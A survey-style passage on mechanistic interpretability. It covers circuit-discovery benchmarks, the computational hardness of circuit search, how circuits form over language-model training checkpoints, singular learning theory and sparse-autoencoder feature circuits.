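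The benchmark ranks methods by two measures from Mueller and colleagues, both of them areas on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size. The circuits range from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The area under the curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (higher is better), and the area between the curve and 1 is the integrated circuit–model distance (lower is better). The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.3 at nearly every size, and another's have 0.9. The first method does better on the performance ratio (1.3 to 0.9), but the second does better on distance (0.1 to 0.3).

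In the original 2025 comparison, attribution methods and learned masks did best, and EAP-IG was generally the strongest. Later that year, three teams entered eight methods in a shared task based on the circuit part of the benchmark. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, improved the scores by combining methods. They averaged the edge scores from several methods, used EAP-IG's scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning's gates, and got their best results by doing both.

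These rankings hold for one way of ablating the rest of the model. Seth and colleagues point out that changing the ablation can reverse the order of two methods, as Miller and colleagues had found. Seth and colleagues' software library includes thirteen search methods. They had tested six on several families of models and the other seven, including RelP and the position-aware version of EAP, only on the indirect object task in GPT-2.

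### How hard the search is

A graph with 32,000 edges has 2 to the power of 32,000 subgraphs, a number with more than 9,600 digits. Many problems with this many possible answers can still be solved efficiently, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proved that for many questions about circuits, no efficient algorithm exists unless standard assumptions in computer science are wrong.

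One such question is whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output on a given input. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast general solution would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Requiring the circuit to work on every input makes the problem harder still. Many of the questions stay intractable even when quantities such as circuit size or network depth are small, and when an approximate answer is enough. The proofs cover plain MLPs, but transformers contain MLP layers, so there is little reason to expect the questions to be easier for transformers.

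Some weaker questions can be answered quickly. For example, a researcher can look for a circuit that works and contains at least one edge it needs. Suppose the edges are listed in any order and removed starting from the top. Removing none of them preserves the output and removing all of them presumably destroys it, so at some point removing one more edge makes the circuit fail. Binary search finds such an edge in about 15 runs for 32,000 edges. The circuit made up of that edge and everything after it in the list works, and fails without that edge, but it may contain thousands of other edges it doesn't need.

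These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out a fast search that does well on the networks and tasks researchers study. Trained networks may have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. But no fast method can guarantee finding the smallest circuit in every network, and ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning don't guarantee it for any particular network. If one of these methods returns a faithful circuit with 500 edges, the model may also have one with 50 that the search missed.

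## From 2023: Following circuits through language-model training

EAP-IG is fast enough for researchers to repeat the search on many copies of one model saved during training. Getting those copies used to be the harder part. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) points out that an open-weights release contains only the final product of a long development process.

### Public checkpoints

*Pythia* (2023) introduced language models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens. Researchers can look up which text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint, and can compare models of different sizes knowing that the training data was the same.

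*OLMo* (2024) provided more than 500 checkpoints per model, with tools for inspecting the training data at each step. *Olmo 3* (2025) extended this to every stage of development, including the later training that produces a reasoning model.

Widely spaced checkpoints can miss brief changes during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints per model over as much as the first trillion tokens of training. That is enough to see the order in which many abilities appear. But the phase change in which induction heads form takes only a few billion tokens, so it could easily fall between two checkpoints.

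### Appearing before an ability is not causing it

A structure that forms just before an ability may be a by-product of training. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single output class. Researchers found that these neurons harmed performance and were left over from early training, although they had once looked like a promising route to interpretability.

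Ablating the structure in the finished model is a better test, but the model may fail only because other parts have adapted to the structure. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) add in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that such an ablation can't show whether the model needed the structure to learn, so they intervened during training.

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. To fill in "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by guessing each word's grammatical partner from the attention patterns and checking the guesses against annotated newspaper text.

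In all three of their training runs, the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score jumped as the drop began and then levelled off while the loss kept falling. The model's score on BLiMP, a test of whether it prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, rose abruptly only after that.

To test the link, they added a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum of attention between grammatically linked words

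A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps were:

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, grammar never improved abruptly. This is much stronger evidence than the order of events alone. But the model still scored 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it learned some grammar by other means. The penalty also discourages attention to some of the most informative words in a sentence, so part of the damage may have little to do with grammar. Rewarding the structure didn't improve grammar, and among ordinary runs with different random seeds, models with more of the structure were no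 more capable.

The brief penalty helped slightly, but the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another strategy, because models under the penalty showed a separate sudden drop in loss at around step 6,000. When they lifted the penalty before that drop, syntactic attention formed as usual. When they lifted it well after the drop, the usual jump in syntactic attention did not occur. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models.

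### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran EAP-IG on checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

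Models of different sizes generally learned a task after training on about the same amount of text, and beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. Name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the indirect object task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how fast these heads form limits how fast models learn the task.

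The heads' roles changed during training, but performance stayed steady throughout. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 raised the logit of the next item in a sequence such as "11, 12", but stopped late in training, just as head 11.0 started doing so.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team worked out the indirect object circuit at the end of training and tested its three steps at earlier checkpoints. The steps were much the same as in GPT-2 small. The main difference is in the last one, where Pythia's name movers have help from copy-suppression heads. These lower the logit of a name that has already appeared, which in Pythia is mostly the wrong name. For each step, path patching gave a ratio:

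share explained = effect of ablating the heads in that role / effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes the network at the wrong level, because the role continues after the component performing it changes.

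However, a share of 50% means that heads outside the description produced the other half of the effect, and the team chose the heads for each role again at every checkpoint. The measurements show that some heads always filled the role, but they might not have done so in the same way. The result also comes from one simple task in one family of models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the circuit for this task in OLMo-2-1B became much less necessary after a final stage of training on curated text.

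### When Pythia preferred the wrong name

Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm only at checkpoints where every type of head was already present. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined the earlier part of training in *Copying Before Suppression* and found that Pythia models get worse at the task before they get better.

At first, the models choose between "Mary" and "John" at random. Accuracy then falls well below 50%, because the models prefer the repeated name, and later rises to nearly 100%. The lowest point, which Dahiya and Blondin call the floor, comes at step 2,000 in the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models and at step 1,000 in the 1-billion-parameter model. At its floor, Pythia-160M chose correctly only 31.7% of the time. Its loss on ordinary text fell steadily over the same period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the drop in accuracy could not be seen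 from the loss.

The dip occurred in all nine additional 160-million-parameter runs with a different random seed, data order or starting weights, and it persisted with new names and sentence templates. In a separately trained copy with checkpoints every 50 steps, the dip reached its lowest point at step 2,850.

Dahiya and Blondin first located the harmful information. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with its value from a prompt that had "Alice" there instead. At the floor, this raised the average logit difference from −0.753 to 0.200. In the finished model, the same change lowered it from 3.790 to −0.333. Random vectors of the same size had almost the same effects, so the effects came mainly from losing the original information rather than from receiving information about Alice. The original information hurts early in training and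 becomes essential later. The effect did not reverse in this way at any other position they tested.

They then looked for heads that promote the wrong name. They used separate prompts to choose a fixed set of heads that seemed harmful at the floor, then replaced each head's output at the final word with its average over prompts with no repeated name. The logit difference rose by 0.804 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.285 in the 410-million one and 0.381 in the 1-billion one.

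These heads copy names. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the values that the heads read at the first "John" with those for "Mary", the heads' contribution shifted from "John" towards "Mary". If the heads had raised the logit for "John" for a reason unrelated to copying, their contribution would not have shifted towards "Mary".

The fully trained models counteract this copying with heads that lower the logit for the repeated name. In Pythia-160M, the most important is head 8.9. When accuracy was lowest, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later, as accuracy recovered, it gave 85%, and by the end of training 93%. Over the same three points, its direct effect on the logit for "John" went from −0.03 to −1.34 to −6.22.

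Finally, they copied the suppressing head's query, key, value and output weights from the end of training into the same head of the early model, at the floor, and changed nothing else.

| Model | Head | Logit difference at floor | After transplant | Share of final improvement | Accuracy after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8.9 | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35% | 69% |
| Pythia-410M | 12.12 | −0.702 | 1.876 | 68% | 89% |
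| Pythia-1B | 11.0 | −0.543 | 0.984 | 41% | 81% |

Unlike activation patching, a transplant brings in no information about the prompt from the finished model. The transplanted head took the early model's own activations as input, so those must already have contained much of the information it needed, but the early model had no head that could use it.

The suppressing head is only part of the explanation, since the transplants didn't fully close the gap. Replacing the head's output in the finished models also left accuracy at 78%, 90% and 99%, from the smallest model to the largest, so other heads must contribute.

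Related reversals occurred in other Pythia sizes, two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, and OLMo-1B, though the early effect in OLMo was small (a rise of 0.045 in the logit difference). On the greater-than task, information about the starting year also hurt at step 1,000 and helped later, but the 410-million-parameter model was already above chance. Dahiya and Blondin established copying followed by suppression only in the three main Pythia models. They don't know why copying comes first, but suppression may be useless until there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the data. Settling this would require changing the training, as with syntactic attention in BERT.

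### Following learned features

Learned features are harder to track across checkpoints than attention heads, which have fixed positions in the network, so that a researcher can find head 8.9 at every checkpoint. Researchers usually find learned features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation with a few active features out of many. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint number their features differently and learn partly different ones, so matching them afterwards is error-prone.

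A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together:

activations at checkpoint t ≈ constant for t + sum over features i of (fᵢ × direction of i at t)

A feature has the same strength fᵢ on a given token at every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own direction for the feature. Training penalises fᵢ multiplied by the direction's length, so the length shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. If the length is near zero up to step 512 and large from step 5,000, the feature formed between those steps.

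Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using one middle layer of each. Most features either existed before training and slowly faded, or began to form around step 1,000. The features' directions also turned sharply at that point, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier directions. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between 10,000 and 100,000.

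This order fits the induction circuit, but the timing fits less well, because induction heads appear in Pythia models at around step 1,000. A feature in one middle layer may therefore be a poor guide to when a circuit first works. Some features were also found before training, when the network had not yet learned anything, so a feature is not necessarily something the network learned. Because fᵢ is shared, a feature that gradually came to respond to different words could look like one feature fading and another forming.

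A feature can also be present without affecting the answer. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated the effect of ablating each feature on grammatical tasks at three checkpoints, and calculated each checkpoint's share:

relative effect at t = |effect at t| / sum of |effects| at all three checkpoints

In Pythia-1B, one feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had shares of 0, 0.18 and 0.82 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Early in training, the important features often detected word fragments, such as "-ans". Later in training, they detected broader groups, such as plural nouns for people. New features kept becoming important after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared between languages replaced some single-language features. The effects were estimated from gradients, and people labelled the features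 by reading examples, which involves some judgement.

### How much of an activation the model needs

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, asked how much of an activation is enough to preserve the output. They studied eight checkpoints from each of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B. At six layers, they split the activations into components and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each one, with a penalty for keeping more. They then rebuilt the activation from the weighted components and ran the rest of the model on it.

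Weights chosen to reproduce the activation kept 73% of the available components, while those chosen to preserve the model's output kept only 6.6%, with a 0.8 percentage point drop in accuracy. The activations rebuilt from this smaller set were hardly closer to the originals than a plain average. Most of the variation in an activation therefore seems to matter little for the next prediction, so a feature that helps reconstruct activations may not be part of a circuit.

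The experiment can't show when a concept becomes sufficient, despite the paper's title, because Bernas and colleagues set no threshold for sufficiency and did not follow individual components from one checkpoint to the next. The models also had no common timetable, as the disturbance to the output grew over training in the Pythia models but shrank in EuroBERT-210M.

### Predict, intervene, design

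Biderman and colleagues propose three increasingly difficult tests of whether researchers understand training. The first is to predict a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it begins. The second is to intervene when a run is going wrong. The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance.

Developers can already predict the loss fairly accurately from a model's size and computing budget. Intervention has begun to work on a small scale. Besides the BERT experiments, *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) selected the first 1.2 billion tokens of a training run to help a circuit form, without changing the overall set of training data. The model still had an advantage on held-out text after ordinary training had continued to 100 billion tokens. Design has barely started. For example, matching the share of women in an image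 generator's training pictures of each profession to employment statistics doesn't make its output match them, and nobody knows what share would.

Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests would not prove understanding. A developer could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trial and error.

There is a reasonable case for studying only the finished model, because it is the one people use, and a company that needs to know why it gave a harmful answer can't wait for a theory of training. Some researchers also doubt that such a theory is possible for systems this complex. Given the stability that Tigges and colleagues found, an analysis of the last checkpoint may also hold for much of the training run. Even studies of training often start with the finished model. Dahiya and Blondin, for example, identified the suppressing head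 there and then traced it back through earlier checkpoints.

Biderman and colleagues accept that fixes after training are often necessary, but argue that they are brittle. Safety training can fail, for instance, when someone rephrases a harmful request in the past tense. They offer less evidence that better-designed training would prevent such failures. You often don't need a released model's training history to explain how it answers a prompt, and the early dip in Pythia makes no difference to someone using the final version. The history matters more when a structure in the finished model might be left over from earlier in training, or when a developer wants the next model to be different.

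## From 2023: Mathematical theories of how circuits form

Checkpoints show when a circuit formed but not why it formed then. A theory would derive the timing from the data, the architecture and the update rule. Most attempts to do this for transformers date from 2023 or later and build on a simpler case that researchers solved ten years earlier.

### A network with an exact solution

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no attention and no nonlinear functions. With one hidden layer, the network computes:

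output = W₂ × W₁ × input

The second layer changes how the network learns, because training now adjusts two weight matrices that multiply each other. It doesn't let the network compute anything new, since the product of two matrices is another matrix.

The theory describes the data by the correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition splits these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength s. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

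From suitable starting weights, each mode develops independently. The network's progress on it depends on two numbers: a, the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to the output pattern. Their product, u = ab, is the amount of the mode learned so far, and the loss is ½(s − u)². If a and b start equal and training takes very small steps, then:

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

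u at time t = s e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + s/u₀)

Here u₀ is the starting value of u, and one unit of time is the inverse of the learning rate. While u is tiny, it grows at a rate proportional to its size, so learning starts slowly and speeds up. It slows as u approaches s, which gives an S-shaped curve. The time to learn half of a mode is ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). If u₀ is one millionth, this time is 1.90 for a mode of strength 4 and 6.91 for a mode of strength 1, which is 3.6 times as long. The ratio approaches 4 as the starting value shrinks.

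| Time | Learned of mode with s = 4 | Learned of mode with s = 1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.49 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.00 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss has two plateaus and two drops, although the update rule never changes. On each plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. These networks have no local minima that are worse than the best solution, so training eventually leaves every plateau. Moving from one saddle point to the next is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Singh and colleagues' toy model of induction heads works the same way, with a product of three numbers instead of two.

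### What changes in a nonlinear network

The formula remained a good approximation when Saxe and colleagues started from small random weights, which make the modes compete. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer learned the same task on a similar schedule, though the researchers warned that the similarity probably depends on the task.

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out that deep linear networks can represent only linear relationships between input and output. An induction head multiplies queries by keys to find a match, which no linear network can do. For a nonlinear network, there is also no general way to calculate modes from the data and predict when the network will learn each one.

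Some of this pattern carries over to nonlinear networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that these networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Smaller starting weights, greater depth and noisier batches strengthen the tendency to learn one component at a time. Researchers have solved particular nonlinear cases, including some models of attention and modular arithmetic, but Simon and colleagues say that each covers only a small part of nonlinear learning and that no unified framework has emerged.

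### Trading accuracy against complexity

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in 2009, starts from Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. Bayesian inference gives every possible setting of the weights a probability, based on how well that setting predicts n training examples. The theory asks which region of settings has the most probability in total. The answer is the region with the lowest free energy, which for large n is approximately:

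free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, and λ measures the complexity of the solution there. A lower λ means more of the nearby settings work almost equally well, which raises the region's total probability.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.5 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.4 and λ = 40. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are 569 and 676, so the simple solution is favoured. With 10,000 examples, they are 5,092 and 4,368, so the complex one is favoured. The loss term grows much faster than the logarithmic term, so more data increasingly favours accuracy.

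The switch is abrupt. The two free energies are equal at about 2,325 examples. Around that point, adding roughly 50 examples shifts the odds from ten to one in favor of the simple solution to ten to one against it.

### The local learning coefficient

The λ of a particular solution is its local learning coefficient. To define it, take all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, their volume is approximately:

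volume ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

Here c is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. In the table, w is a weight, and a and b are the two weights from the linear network.

| Loss near the minimum | λ | Volume when ε becomes 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 10,000 times smaller |
| w² | ½ | 100 times smaller |
| w⁴ | ¼ | 10 times smaller |
| (4 − ab)², near a = b = 2 | ½ | about 100 times smaller |

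The last example has two weights but the same λ as a single weight, because raising a and lowering b to match leaves the loss unchanged. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that in a regular model, where no such trade-offs exist, λ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks are singular models, meaning that at some settings of the weights, some changes to them don't affect the predictions, so λ can be much lower.

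Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced a way to estimate λ in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023):

1. Start from the weights at a checkpoint.
2. Repeatedly take a small step down the gradient, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards the checkpoint.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss and multiply by nβ, where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

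estimated λ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint)

If nβ is 1,000 and the pull is negligible, a loss of w² rises by 0.0005 on average, which gives the correct value of ½. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum and rises by only 0.00025, which gives ¼.

The Hessian, a table of the loss's curvature in every direction, is a more common tool for studying the shape of the loss. It doesn't distinguish a loss of w⁴ from a loss that doesn't depend on w, because both have zero curvature at w = 0.

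### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression in context, inferring a new linear rule from the examples in each sequence.

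They divided training wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the network within each stage. Unlike the progress measures for grokking, this requires no knowledge of the circuit beforehand. Each model had five stages. The language model's were:

| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use token positions |
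| 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began reading from and writing to shared parts of the residual stream. This happened before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably, so part of the circuit was in place well before the abrupt improvement.

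The regression model first learned to predict zero, the best answer without using the context. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the context. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. In the same period, many weights in its last normalisation layer fell to zero and the coefficient dropped sharply. Hoogland and colleagues suspect these two changes are connected, because the output no longer depended on many of the parameters.

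The coefficient λ also fell in the language model's third stage, while previous-token heads were forming. BERT and grokking networks simplify during training too, but neither theory fully accounts for this. Deep linear networks only add modes, and in the usual free-energy transition, loss falls and complexity rises. A fall in λ at the same loss would lower the free energy, but this doesn't explain why the fall happens when it does.

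The best outside evidence for these stages is the induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues had already found by other means. Similar stages appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. However, they looked for changes in the network only after they had the stage boundaries, and someone who takes enough measurements will find a change in almost any interval. This is less of a worry because they found nothing in either model's fifth stage. They make no causal claim, and the coefficient didn't predict which circuit would form. A harder test would be to use the coefficient to find an unknown circuit and then confirm the circuit by ablation.

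A single number for the whole network also can't show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced versions of the coefficient for individual parts of the network and for particular kinds of data. To measure one attention head, the sampler varies only that head's weights and holds the rest of the network fixed. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of general text would show how the head's complexity depends on the kind of data. A researcher still has to work out what the head does.

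### Problems with the estimate

The coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't at one. If the loss can still fall, the sampler may find weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate can become negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by pulling the sampled weights more strongly toward the checkpoint.

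But a strong pull changes the estimate. At strength γ, the estimate for a loss of w² becomes nβ/(2nβ + γ). If nβ is 1,000 and γ is 2,000, the result is ¼, which is the correct value for w⁴, instead of ½. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) therefore recommends a setting that lets the sampler cover the whole minimum without reaching neighbouring ones. Nobody knows exactly where one minimum ends and the next begins in a large network, so changes in the estimate under fixed settings are easier to trust than its absolute value.

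*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that the theory also assumes n independent examples, whereas a language model's training loss covers many overlapping stretches of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues tried a version of the loss that avoids this overlap and found little difference. They also report that Lau and colleagues' method accurately recovered the coefficient of a nearby minimum in trained networks.

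### Is training like Bayesian inference?

A bigger difficulty is that gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference compares all settings at once, while gradient descent follows one path through them and can miss a region with lower free energy if no downhill path leads there. In Bayesian inference, the region assigned the most probability also changes as the number of examples grows, but a training step isn't the same as an additional example.

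The linear network has all its training data from the first step, so n never changes, but its loss still falls in sudden drops. These drops happen because small weights take time to grow, and they don't require free energies to cross. A sudden drop in a transformer's loss is therefore weak evidence for the Bayesian account.

There is some evidence for a connection. Hoogland and colleagues cite experiments by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Bayesian inference and gradient descent both switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly at the switches. Hoogland and colleagues still say the general relationship "remains to be understood". The coefficient may be a useful measurement of training even if free energy doesn't drive training.

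### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is beginning to emerge, and they proposed the name "learning mechanics". Researchers know the update rule and can record every weight and gradient, so nothing about the process is hidden. The obstacle is complexity, which physicists have often dealt with by finding simple cases and averages. The argument rests on five bodies of work, each with a counterpart in physics:

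| Body of work | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable cases | deep linear networks | the hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | infinitely wide networks | a gas with infinitely many particles |
| Simple empirical laws | loss falling as a power of computing budget | Kepler's laws of planetary motion |
| Theories of training settings | learning rates that suit both narrow and wide networks | scaling analysis |
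| Universal behaviour | similar representations in different networks | unrelated materials behaving alike near a phase transition |

One of the empirical laws concerns sharpness, the loss's largest curvature in any direction. When training uses the whole dataset at every step, sharpness rises until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays near that value. The number comes from a simple calculation. If the loss is ½hw², one step of gradient descent gives:

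new w = (1 − learning rate × h) × w

With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w settles towards zero. At 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w swings back and forth by growing amounts. In a real network, these swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Researchers can explain this balance well, but they have no quantitative explanation for why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

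The work on training settings already lets developers choose a learning rate on a small model and use it for a much wider one, provided they scale the starting weights and updates correctly. Theory has been less successful with scaling laws. Developers can fit a curve to the loss of smaller models, but no theory reliably predicts from the data and architecture alone how steep that curve will be.

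Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They say interpretability is still largely qualitative and relies on human judgement, while learning mechanics, as a mathematical theory of learning, would be too low-level to explain what a feature means. Learning mechanics could test claims that circuit researchers often take for granted, such as that features correspond to directions or that a circuit uses a limited set of the network's parts. It could also explain how mechanisms develop. Circuit researchers, in turn, would supply phenomena for the theory to explain. Simon and colleagues think singular learning theory has the same goal but uses different tools.

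This division of labour is sensible, but most of the five bodies of work describe averages over a whole network or dataset, which can hide a circuit. For example, a theory that perfectly predicted Pythia-160M's loss on ordinary text would not have revealed the copying heads that made the model assign the wrong name a higher probability.

### What does training select?

Some people explain the formation of circuits by analogy with evolution: circuits compete, and gradient descent strengthens those that lower the loss. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argued in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a November essay on the forum LessWrong, that the analogy leaves out the hardest part, which is defining a circuit and its environment. The analogy's predictions depend heavily on these definitions, and the obvious ones don't seem consistent. The author once treated them as details to fill in later,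 but now considers them the main problem.

In Pythia-160M, for example, head 4.6 stopped being a name mover during training, but other heads took over the role. The unit of selection therefore survived if it is the role, but not if it is the head's circuit.

Defining a circuit by what it computes doesn't solve the problem either, as the linear network shows. With a mode of strength 4, the weights a = 1 and b = 1 compute exactly the same thing as a = 2 and b = ½, because both products are 1. But the product grows at this rate:

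growth of ab = (a² + b²) × (s − ab)

The first pair gives 2 × 3 = 6 and the second gives 4.25 × 3 = 12.75. Two circuits that do the same job equally well can therefore grow at very different speeds during training.

The essay also distinguishes two pictures of where circuits come from, "prune" and "precipitate". The names suggest that circuits either remain after training removes everything else or grow from small seeds. *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions*, a forum post, describes a version of the second picture. In this version, accidental alignments between weights and patterns in the data create many weak "proto-features" near the start of training, and loose links between these form "proto-circuits". The shared use of the residual stream before induction heads appeared fits this picture, but it would also fit a circuit that training assembled gradually without a seed from the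 random starting weights.

CarolusRenniusVitellius proposes working backwards, treating the parts of a network that training strengthens or weakens together as a circuit. In a linear network with suitable starting weights, this would recover the modes, since a and b rise together and each mode develops independently. In a transformer, many circuits share the same heads and neurons, so parts that strengthen together may belong to several circuits.

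## From 2024: Circuits built from learned features

Heads and polysemantic neurons are awkward units for describing a circuit. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who finds this neuron in a circuit can't tell from that alone which of those roles it has there.

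In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that were easier to interpret. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, the same tool worked on models with billions of parameters. Researchers then began to build circuits from such features.

### Sparse autoencoders

To describe an activation vector x with a few features out of many, a sparse autoencoder computes how active each feature i is, then rebuilds x from the features' directions:

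fᵢ = ReLU(encoder vector of i · x + bias of i)

reconstruction = constant + sum over i of (fᵢ × direction of i)

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimise:

loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ × sum of fᵢ

The last term is the sparsity penalty. Suppose x is (4, 3) and the available directions, all of length 1, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), for a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.8, 0.6), for a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower.

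A sparse autoencoder learns its features without anyone choosing them in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that training the autoencoder requires only unlabelled activations and far less computing power than training the language model. Researchers name each feature afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active.

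### Feature circuits and a biased classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* used such features as the nodes of circuits in Pythia-70M. Its autoencoders missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so the paper added each reconstruction error to the graph as a separate node. It then kept the nodes and edges with the largest gradient-based attribution scores.

On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the advantage of features, because one error node can carry as much information as a whole activation vector. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

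To continue "The athlete that the managers like", the model must choose "does" over "do". In the circuit for such sentences, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the clause after the subject and help carry this information to the end of the clause, where further features promote the matching verb form. The team kept this circuit to 86 nodes so that people could label every node, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

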